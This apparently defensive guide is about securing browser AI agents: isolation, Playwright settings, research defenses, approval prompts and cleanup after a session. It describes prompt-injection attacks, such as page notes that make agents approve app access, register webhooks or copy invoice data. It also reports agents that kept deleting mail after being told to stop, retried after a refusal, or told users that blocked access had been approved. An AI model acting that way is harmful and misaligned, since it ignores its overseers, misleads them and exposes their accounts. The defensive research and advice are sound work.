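Using a separate computer protects against different attacks than limiting which accounts the browser is signed in to. On a separate computer, AutoJack would have started its program away from the user's files, but an agent there could still forward the user's mail if the user had signed in to the mailbox. An agent whose browser is signed in only to the expenses system can't forward anyone's mail, but it could still read files on its computer if it can run code.

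### Separate browsers, accounts and computers

The table lists the main limits, starting with those that would protect the most if an attacker took full control of the agent. The order is rough because some limits protect accounts and others protect the computer.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Access to the user's files, everyday sign-ins and localhost | Accounts signed in there | New sign-ins; some sites block it, and it may not reach internal systems |
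| Virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one | The same | Accounts signed in there, shared folders, perhaps other devices on the network | Setting up and updating a second system |
| Separate operating-system user | Ordinary access to the main user's files and browser profiles | Localhost, and files that every user can read | Switching users, new sign-ins |
| Separate browser profile signed in to one site | Use of the user's other accounts | Everything the one account can do; files and localhost | One sign-in |
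| Limited account on the website | Whatever the website refuses to that account | Whatever the account can still see or do | Someone has to create it, and many sites don't offer one |
| Fewer tools | Actions that need the missing tools | Anything the remaining tools can do | Some tasks become impossible |
| Site list | Accidental visits to other sites | Redirects and deliberate workarounds | Pages may break if the list is incomplete |
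| File restriction | Accidental use of files outside the workspace | Deliberate workarounds, and other tools such as a terminal | Copying files into the workspace |

For an expense claim, a separate browser profile gives the most protection for the least effort. The task involves two sites, but the user can keep to one site per profile by splitting the task into two separate agent sessions. In the first, the agent downloads the invoice using a profile signed in only to the supplier's portal. In the second, the agent files the claim using a profile signed in only to the expenses system. A hostile message in the portal then can't direct an agent that can submit claims, unless the attacker gets text into the invoice or into a memory that both sessions share.

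A limited account works even if every other protection fails, because the website enforces the limits. Some expenses systems let an employee appoint a delegate who can prepare claims but not submit them. If the agent signs in as the delegate, the server will block it from submitting a claim, no matter what the agent has read.

Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer matters most when the agent has a terminal or can run code outside the browser. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists containers, microVMs and gVisor as ways to confine an agent. A container shares the core of the operating system with the computer's other programs, so a flaw in that core could let the agent out. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own core, and gVisor is a layer that handles a program's requests before they reach the real system. All three take some technical skill to set up, and none protects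 accounts that the user signs in to inside them.

### Fewer tools

Users can limit an agent's access by limiting which tools it has. Playwright's server leaves some groups of tools off, including the group for browser storage, unless the user adds them with `--caps`. Some agent programs also let the user switch off individual tools.

Limiting the agent's tools may hinder its work less than expected. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with only 16 of Playwright's 23 core tools. An unrestricted agent given all 23 never used the other seven in ordinary tasks. But one of those seven was file upload, which the expense claim needs.

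Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues for agents that do one kind of job, with limits written into their code instead of left to the model's judgement. An agent for expense claims might have one tool for downloading an invoice and another for preparing a claim. Vardanyan considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email, a bank account and company systems. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent and spent a year running one on real work.

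### Why Playwright's site lists and file limits aren't enough

Playwright can restrict the browser to particular sites. For the expense task, with invented addresses, the line in the server's settings would be:

```json
"args": ["@playwright/mcp@latest", "--isolated",
  "--allowed-origins=https://portal.example;https://expenses.example"]
```

The list must also include any other site the pages load material from, such as the employer's sign-on service. The `--blocked-origins` option instead lists sites to block, and Playwright checks it before the list of allowed sites.

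Playwright describes these lists and its file restriction as "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". A security boundary has to stop someone who is deliberately trying to get past it. The site lists don't affect redirects, which are replies from a website that send the browser to another address. If the supplier's portal has a link that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, an attacker could use it to send the agent to another site. An agent with the run-code tool could also use a script to get around both the site lists and the file restriction.

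For real isolation, Playwright tells users to rely on "client-level permissions". The client is the agent program, such as Claude Desktop or Codex. If the user has switched off the run-code tool in the client, calls to that tool never reach the server.

Permissions for tools can't keep an agent off a particular site, though, because an ordinary click can take it there. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that blocking an agent from opening the website Hacker News directly didn't keep it away, because the agent could search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

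Staying signed out of a site protects the user's account there even if the agent reaches the site. To stop the agent from reaching it, the user needs a rule outside the browser, such as a firewall on the virtual machine that allows only the two sites and the services they depend on. Meng and colleagues point out that such filters block reliably but coarsely. On an everyday computer, the same rule would also cut off the user's other programs.

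Anyone who adds a site list in extension mode should test it by asking the agent to open a forbidden site, because the server ignores its other browser settings in that mode.

Playwright's `--secrets` option lets the agent sign in by typing a placeholder, which the server replaces with the real password. The server also removes the password from any text it returns to the model. Playwright says this isn't a security boundary either. A password visible in a screenshot would presumably still reach the model.

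### Chrome's origin sets and action checker

Google has built stronger limits into its own agent, Gemini in Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that Chrome uses what Google calls Agent Origin Sets to list the origins the agent may use for each task. When the planning model proposes a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether the task needs it. This function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so an attacker can't influence it directly through a page.

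The full design has two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. In the expense task, a site for looking up exchange rates could be read-only. The portal and the expenses system would be read-writable, because the agent has to press buttons on both. The mailbox would be in neither set, so Chrome wouldn't send its contents to the model. It also wouldn't send an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site.

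Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, a few weeks after Parker's post, that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other sites.

Chrome also has a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action before Chrome performs it. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content. If the planning model proposed opening the mailbox during an expense claim, the critic should reject the action and send the planner feedback. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Because the critic has little information, it may be worse at catching a suitable action with wrong details, such as a claim for $1,864.00 instead of $186.40.

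To stop the agent from leaking information in a web address, Chrome lets the model open an address it has written itself only if that address is already known and public.

Google hasn't published attack success rates for these limits. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested a similar checker and a planner shielded from page content in BrowserOS. These defenses stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Google describes its limits only for Gemini in Chrome, so a user who connects another agent through an extension or remote debugging shouldn't expect them to apply.

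### A same-origin policy for agents

Origin sets limit which sites an agent can use, but information can still leak between two permitted sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* proposes SOPGuard to limit these leaks, and the researchers built it into BrowserOS.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises the text or calculates something from it, the result gets the same label. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin and asks for the user's approval if they differ. In the expense task, the invoice amount would carry the supplier's label, so the user would have to approve typing it into the claim form.

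SOPGuard relies on the model to identify which pages the information in a summary came from. GPT-5.4's labels closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 even when the information came from ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so using a cheaper model weakens the protection.

Without SOPGuard, attacks refined by a program made BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 copy private data to another site in 31–100% of runs, depending on the sites. SOPGuard reduced the rate to zero. It also reduced the rate from 100% to zero in a test without an attacker, where the agent summarised a page with another site embedded in it. The researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the zero rate depends on the user's decisions. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling succeeded slightly more often, but took far more attempts to develop.

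SOPGuard had no significant effect on the number of tasks completed. On the Mind2Web benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.328 without it and 0.324 with it. Tasks took 2–6% longer with SOPGuard.

Looking for hostile text was less reliable than restricting where data can go. Each of the five detectors the researchers tried missed many attacks or raised many false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1% of hostile pages but flagged 6–44% of harmless ones, depending on the site.

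### SPIDES: tracking trust as well as origin

Zverev and colleagues argue that checking origins misses some attacks and interrupts harmless tasks. In one of their tests, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In another test, the agent only had to carry a product name between two sites to check a discount, and SOPGuard interrupted every run.

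SPIDES gives each part of a page two labels, one for whether the site's operator vouches for the content and one for who may read it. On the supplier's portal, a message from another customer would be untrusted. The invoice amount would be trusted but private, readable only by the user and the expenses system.

At first, the agent receives a placeholder such as `[var_2]` for anything untrusted or private. It can put the amount's placeholder into the claim form without seeing the number, and SPIDES fills in the real value. If the agent needs information from hidden text, it can query a second model that has no tools, although SPIDES hides the answer too. The agent can also reveal the text to itself, but this restricts what it can do for the rest of the session.

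To apply those restrictions, SPIDES tracks whether the session is trusted and the set of readers *R* who may receive what the agent has seen. The session starts as trusted, with everyone in *R*. Revealing untrusted text to the agent makes the session untrusted. Revealing private text whose permitted readers are *R′* reduces *R* to *R* ∩ *R′*, the readers in both sets.

On a site the user trusts, the agent can click, submit a form or open an address without approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action. It can type without submitting, or act on other sites, if the receiving site is permitted to read everything the agent has seen and is sending. SPIDES asks the user to approve anything else, except running code, which it always blocks. An agent that had revealed the customer's message to itself would therefore need approval to press "Submit claim".

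These rules don't prevent honest mistakes. If the agent has seen nothing untrusted, SPIDES lets it send private data anywhere, so it could still choose the wrong Sarah as approver.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they built and labelled themselves. They assumed that once a model had read an attacker's instructions, the attacker could choose the model's next actions. SPIDES reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all five models. The table combines the study's results for different kinds of attack and task, weighted by the number of each.

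| Model | Attack success without SPIDES | Tasks completed without SPIDES | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 58.2% | 67.1% |

The attack success rates without a defense are much higher than an attacker could expect in practice, because the test removes most of the model's own resistance. Under the same conditions, 53–73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. The gain for Claude Opus 5.5 occurred because safety filters had refused some tasks in which passwords or phishing messages were visible, and SPIDES avoided some of those refusals by hiding the material.

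SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. Model costs roughly doubled, from $0.17–0.66 per task to $0.37–1.42.

The main obstacle is that website operators have to add the labels. SPIDES can't distinguish a customer's message from the rest of the supplier's portal until the supplier labels it. The user also has to list which sites to trust, and SPIDES doesn't protect private data on a site missing from that list.

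### ceLLMate: checking what the browser sends

ceLLMate also depends on websites, but it checks the requests that leave the browser instead of the agent's clicks. A click at a certain point on the screen could do anything, whereas a particular request to GitLab always adds an access key.

The website publishes an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The website or another trusted party also writes rules for those actions. A model chooses the rules that the task needs, using only what the user asked for and the descriptions of the rules, so text on a page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension blocks every request that the selected rules don't allow.

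For the expense task, the rules might allow one claim of up to $200. They have to limit the number of claims as well as the amount. Meng and colleagues explain that an agent with only a $50 limit per purchase could check out two carts at $49 each.

In the researchers' tests, ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts that attempted the actions of a fully hijacked agent on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker as a collaborator. The scripts didn't need to fool a model, and the study doesn't report how many would succeed without ceLLMate. When the researchers ran the original benchmark's attacks against real models, fewer than 17% succeeded.

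The ceLLMate paper does not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under the system. In a separate test, three models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in every category. Some of their mistakes left out a rule the task needed, which would have stopped the agent partway. A series of page visits took 7–15% longer with ceLLMate.

ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the rules allow. An agent with permission to submit a claim could still put an attacker's text in it. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSocket messages, and it assumes that the agent can't use developer tools or local files. Someone using Playwright would at least have to switch off the run-code tool.

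### CaMeL: planning before looking at the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which the model that decides what to do never sees the screen. It writes a complete program from the user's request, with branches for the different things that might appear. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. A second model looks at the screen and supplies the details the program needs, such as whether a sign-in page is open or where a button is, but it can't add steps. A message in the supplier's portal therefore can't make the agent open the mailbox unless the program already included that step.

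The design assumes the planner can predict what the agent will encounter. Attackers can also still influence which branch the program takes, which the researchers call branch steering. In one attack, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Programs commonly include a step to handle these notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Additional checks stopped some versions of this attack but not others. The researchers report no overall attack success rate, with or without the design.

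The protected agent completes far fewer tasks. On OSWorld, it kept at most 57% of a frontier model's performance, and only with five tries per task. On the same 109 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28% of the time with one try. Counting the best of five tries is reasonable in a benchmark but not in work such as filing expenses, where an employee can't submit five claims and keep the correct one. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

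The researchers found that the planner's quality mattered most. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so the loss would probably be smaller today.

### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

Someone could object that strict limits take away so many of the advantages of using one's own browser that the user might as well file the claim by hand.

The objection is convincing for CaMeL, which makes the agent fail at many tasks it could otherwise complete. It is much weaker for limits that let the agent see the page and restrict only where information goes. SOPGuard made no significant difference to how many tasks the agent completed. SPIDES reduced task completion by about 5–11 percentage points for three models and did not reduce it for the other two. An expense claim needs two accounts, so keeping the agent away from the bank and the mailbox doesn't make the claim harder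 to file.

A more serious problem is that users can't get most of this protection yet. SOPGuard exists only in a modified version of BrowserOS, and few websites are likely to have the labels or sitemaps that SPIDES and ceLLMate need. In a December 2026 survey listed in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found gaps that need more work. For now, a separate profile provides much of the same protection between sites, but users have to sign in again.

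### What an employer can enforce

An employer can restrict agents through browser policies, which employees can't change. Chrome and Edge both have an "Allow remote debugging" policy, which permits remote debugging unless an administrator disables it. Tenable's *2.32 Ensure 'Allow remote debugging' is set to 'Disabled'* recommends disabling it in Chrome because some attack tools use the feature to extract information or insert malicious code. According to Microsoft's *Allow remote debugging*, the change takes effect in Edge only after the browser restarts.

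Both pages describe the policy in terms of the switches that open a debugging port or pipe when the browser starts. It is unclear whether the policy also blocks the newer setting at `chrome://inspect`, so an administrator should test that separately.

Agents that connect through an extension don't need those switches. The employer can control them with Chrome's ExtensionSettings policy, which can allow only approved extensions or block every extension that requests a particular permission. Blocking the `debugger` permission would stop Microsoft's extension, Playwriter, and any later extension that works the same way. Developers may need an exception.

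Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* explains that such policies can apply to a managed work account on any device where the employee signs in to Chrome with it, or to an enrolled browser even if nobody signs in. Neither option covers an employee who opens the expenses system at home in a personal browser. To prevent that, the employer would have to restrict which devices can sign in to the expenses system.

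Current official advice covers AI agents in general, with little specific to browsers. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version advises organisations to consider alternatives to an agent for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value, because these may be less risky. For expense claims, an employer could ask the supplier to send invoices directly to the expenses system.

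The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents to be most useful for tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Expense claims are repetitive and well understood, and a limited account would help make them low risk.

On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and shouldn't rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software. For higher-risk uses, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the agency recommends a secure sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can reach only what it needs.

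### Limits for four common tasks

The right limits depend on what the task needs and how much harm could be done through the account. This table includes only limits available now.

| Task | Browser and accounts | Other limits | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | An isolated or remote browser with no accounts signed in | No file upload or run-code tool | The page gives the agent false information |
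| Debugging an internal dashboard | A separate profile with a test account; the everyday browser only if the fault appears nowhere else, and then a work profile without private accounts | Test data where possible, and no terminal unless the repair needs one | The agent changes something the account can edit, or company data reaches the model provider |
| Filing the expense claim | Two isolated sessions, one signed in to the portal and the other to the expenses system | A delegate account if available, only the invoice in the workspace, and no run-code tool | A wrong amount or approver, or hostile text in the invoice |
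| Online banking | No agent access; the user downloads a statement and gives the agent a copy | Account numbers removed from the copy, and no banking sign-in in the agent's browser | The agent misreads the statement, or the provider stores private spending details |

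## Supervising a session, ending it and checking afterwards

Limits set before a session can't prevent every mistake or attack. The user can catch some by watching the session and approving important steps, and find others by checking afterwards.

### During the session

1. Keep the agent's window in view. If the agent is working in your everyday browser, put its tab in a separate window before you start.
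2. Tell the agent where to stop, for example by asking it to fill in the claim for INV-2047 and leave it as a draft. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and dry runs because the user can still correct them.
3. Require approval for sending a message, submitting a form, paying, deleting, giving a person or app access, and changing security settings such as a recovery address.
4. Before approving, read the page as well as the prompt. For the expense claim, compare the amount, invoice number and approver with what you expect.
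5. Interrupt the agent as soon as it does something the task doesn't need, such as opening your mailbox.

It's best to know where the stop control is before you need it. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user can stop the agent by clicking Stop in the chat, clicking "Take over task" on the agent's tab, or closing that tab. With Microsoft's extension, the cancel button in Chrome's debugging bar ends the connection.

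Typing "stop" into the chat is less reliable than closing the browser or quitting the agent program, which work whether or not the model follows instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Closing the browser or quitting the program still can't withdraw a claim the agent has already submitted.

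An agent may keep trying after you refuse a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If an agent asks for something alarming, ending the session is safer than clicking "Deny" and letting it continue.

Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Chat mode only reads open tabs, while its Work mode can also act in them. Chat mode is the better choice when the user only needs a page explained, for example to answer a question about an invoice.

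### What the products ask you to approve

Agent programs differ in how often they ask for approval. This table applies the main designs to the expense claim:

| Design | Current example | Requests during the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve" | Up to ten, one for each call | The user may stop reading them |
| Each site | Claude in Chrome, "Allow all for this website" | About two, one for each site | Covers most of what the agent can do on the site |
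| Each consequential action | Gemini in Chrome's auto browse | A few, including the start and the submission | The software has to recognise which actions matter |
| Automatic review | Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" | Only those the review passes to the user | The review can miss a bad action |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes automatic review as the default in the extension's newer side panel, which runs as a Claude Cowork session. Claude checks each action for signs of prompt injection or data theft and blocks those it judges unsafe. If actions are blocked repeatedly, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step. For work involving money, messages or important files, Anthropic suggests watching the session closely or switching to manual approval.

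Even after the user allows everything on a site, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. Anthropic also prohibits purchases, account creation and permanent deletions in every mode. The guide is less clear about "Skip all approvals" (formerly "Act without asking"). It describes Claude as never pausing to ask in this mode, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in any mode, so a user can't count on being asked.

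Google's agent presents a plan before it starts. It aims to ask again before sending communications, changing the user's data, submitting forms or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. It may hand control back so the user can complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

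With Playwright, the approval prompts come from the agent program, which may ask about each tool. Approving by tool is a poor way to separate harmless actions from serious ones, because the agent uses `browser_click` both to open a new claim and to submit it. A user who tires of the prompts and chooses "always allow" for that tool has also approved the submission. It is better to keep approval on for clicks, or to have the agent stop at a draft that you submit yourself.

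### How well people judge the requests

Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them. Participants approved every action themselves, had a model review the actions and pass some to them, or set standing rules in advance.

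| Design | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked.

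The reviewing model had referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so in that group a person approved every one that went ahead. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since people who saw 10 prompts did about as well as people who saw 18. Approval depended heavily on the action. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have been happy for it to make the call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. People may also have been less careful because nothing real was at stake.

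The information in the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the user knows what the file contains.

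The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, 20 people for each, and collected 960 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
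| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information. After adjustment, the consequence summary did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

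Outside experiments, many people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but they suggest that a user should require approval only for the few actions that matter, because someone facing hundreds of prompts is likely to switch them off.

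### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

Users are even worse at spotting an attack when nobody has told them to expect one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, the agent helped with email but also sent private information in a reply and deleted the evidence.

With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of participants reported something unusual. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants under all three kinds of warning. Only 2.7% of people correctly identified an attack.

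The researchers used models such as GPT-4o and arranged for the attacks to work nearly every time, so the study measures only how often people notice a successful attack. It is still strong evidence against relying on users to notice one while they are concentrating on an invoice.

Supervision works better against some visible tricks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people either completed web tasks themselves or watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, and could pause or reject its actions. Each page contained a manipulative design. When supervising, people avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, they avoided a harmful preselected option 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone.

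This improvement came largely from stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected. People also tended to look only at what the agent had selected and miss the rest of the page. For example, someone watching an agent fill in an expense claim might follow each field it completes but overlook the approver's name, which the form had supplied by default.

Planning the task with the agent beforehand may help more than watching it closely. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the supervision was based on a plan. But once such an action was visible, people using plan-based supervision were not much better at correcting it. Before the agent opens anything, a user can agree with it on the two websites, the invoice and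 the stopping point.

### When the agent presses "Approve" itself

Many services show a consent screen so that no app can access an account unless its owner clicks to approve it. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), Hossen tested whether text on another page could make an agent click approve instead.

In the first scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A note on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the work and told the reader to use the "default positive option". The agent followed a link to a different site and approved a third-party app's access to the account. In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. The agent registered an outside address as a webhook, so the service would have automatically sent the account's billing events there.

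Hossen used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the open-source agent browser-use. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs of the main test, 53 with the consent screen and 20 with the webhook. In 92 runs with a harmless note in place of the hostile one, the agent never took either action.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that page text was untrusted. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. Only one of ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the text as untrusted and used standard consent wording. An instruction that seems to work on obvious test pages may fail on ordinary ones.

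The proposed defence is a server-side check. Before the agent starts, the server receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as a particular app's access to a particular account. It rejects any approval that isn't on the list. The agent still tried to grant access in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the server rejected every attempt. The server allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. In five further runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to a different account from the one the user had named, and the server rejected those attempts too.

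The result shows that the check works when the list is correct, but a correct list is easier to arrange in a test than on a real service. Hossen's program could produce the list only for two fixed forms of request. A real service would also need a way to tell that an agent was using the session, and would have to receive the list through a channel that web pages couldn't influence. Some services ask the user to sign in again before approving access, but the test server never did.

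The 100% success rate also may not hold for every agent. Neither model is among today's strongest, and a less direct note succeeded in only four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the labelled pages. Still, the expense task carries a similar risk, because a note in the expenses system could claim that receipts won't upload until the user connects their mailbox. A user who has asked only for an expense claim should refuse to connect it.

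The agent's report at the end may also mislead the user. In 49 of 53 consent attacks that the server had blocked, the agent told the user to approve the access as a next step, and a user who did so would have completed the attack. In two others, it wrongly said that the access had been approved.

### Ending the access

Closing the chat may leave the connection in place. To end it:

1. Stop the task and quit the agent program, which normally stops the Playwright server it started. If you started the server yourself with `--port`, stop it in its own terminal window. Cancel any recurring tasks too. In ChatGPT, they are on the Schedules page.
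2. Press the cancel button in Chrome's debugging bar. If you don't plan to use the extension again soon, switch it off or remove it at `chrome://extensions`.
3. If you allowed remote debugging, return to `chrome://inspect/#remote-debugging` and switch it off. If you started a separate Chrome with a debugging port, close that browser completely.
4. If you used the token that skips the approval page, delete it from the agent program's settings and replace it. Playwright's introduction to its server doesn't explain how, so look for an option on the extension's status page. If there is none, remove the extension and install it again, then check that the token has changed.
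5. Withdraw any lasting permissions. In Claude's extension settings, these are under "Your approved sites". In Chrome's settings, switch off "Let Gemini browse for you". Google Password Manager separately lists the sites where Gemini may sign in for you.
6. Sign out of the accounts in the agent's browser and delete any file of saved sign-ins.

After ending a session, you can test whether the agent still has access by starting it again and asking it to open a harmless page in your everyday browser. The attempt should fail or require a new approval. If the page opens without one, some part of the connection is still active.

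Don't rely on the connection timing out. Playwright closes a browser that it started without a visible window after an hour without tool calls. It sets no default limit for a browser connected through `--extension` or `--cdp-endpoint`, so an agent that finishes a claim at noon may still be connected in the evening. The user can set a limit of five minutes by adding this to `args`:

```json
"--idle-timeout=300000"
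```

In these two modes, the timeout disconnects the server but leaves the pages open. It counts only the agent's inactivity, so the connection stays open if the user goes to lunch while the agent keeps working.

### Checking afterwards

Check the accounts themselves, preferably on a device the agent hasn't used, because its final message may be wrong. For the expense task, the checks would be:

| Where to look | What to look for |
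|---|---|
| The expenses system | One claim for INV-2047, for $186.40, with the right receipt and approver; unchanged bank details |
| Sent mail and messages | Anything you didn't write, including in the drafts and deleted folders |
| Orders and payments | A purchase, subscription or new payee, particularly in the supplier's portal |
| Authorised apps | A new app with access to your mailbox or files, including the expenses system |
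| Mail forwarding and filters | A new forwarding address, or a rule that hides or deletes messages |
| Downloads and the workspace | Anything besides the invoice, especially a program or an instructions file |
| Active sign-ins | An unfamiliar device, place or time |
| The agent's log | Sites, uploads or scripts the claim didn't need |

An agent in the user's everyday browser shares the user's session, so an account's list of sign-ins may show only the user's own computer even if the agent used the account.

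The log can fill this gap if the user can read the individual tool calls. In the ten-call example, the user should find two websites, one download and one upload. Google marks the pages that Gemini visited with an icon in Chrome's history, and Claude's extension settings include a permission history. Neither is a full record of what the agent typed or pressed.

The mailbox checks matter less if the user ran the task in two isolated sessions and the employer's single sign-on didn't also open the mailbox. If the agent worked in the everyday profile, the user should check every signed-in account that could be used to do serious damage, starting with email. Checking again after a few days may reveal a late delivery notice or a password-reset message.

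### If something is wrong

Suppose the claim is correct, but the user finds a new forwarding address in their work mailbox. They should take these steps in order:

1. Disconnect the agent using the procedure above. Don't ask it to repair the damage, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.
2. Save the agent's log and take screenshots of the forwarding rule. This should take only a minute or two.
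3. If money has moved, call the bank. For a work account, tell the employer's security team now, since they may be able to end every session and look for other affected accounts.
4. From a clean device, change the mailbox password and sign out all other sessions. Remove the forwarding address, any unfamiliar apps, and any recovery address or phone number that isn't yours.
5. Look for password-reset messages, including deleted ones. Repeat the previous step for each account they mention, then for any other important account the agent could reach.
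6. Correct the remaining damage, such as by withdrawing a false claim. Warn anyone who received a message or whose information leaked, and report the incident to the agent's provider.

If the agent ran an unfamiliar program, it is safest to disconnect the computer from the network immediately after stopping the agent. It is also safest not to type new passwords on that computer until someone competent has checked it or reinstalled its operating system.

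Changing the password is not enough because it may block only future sign-ins. Some sites keep existing sessions open, and an authorised app's token may keep working too. The mail service would also keep sending every new message to the attacker's forwarding address, which needs neither a session nor a token.
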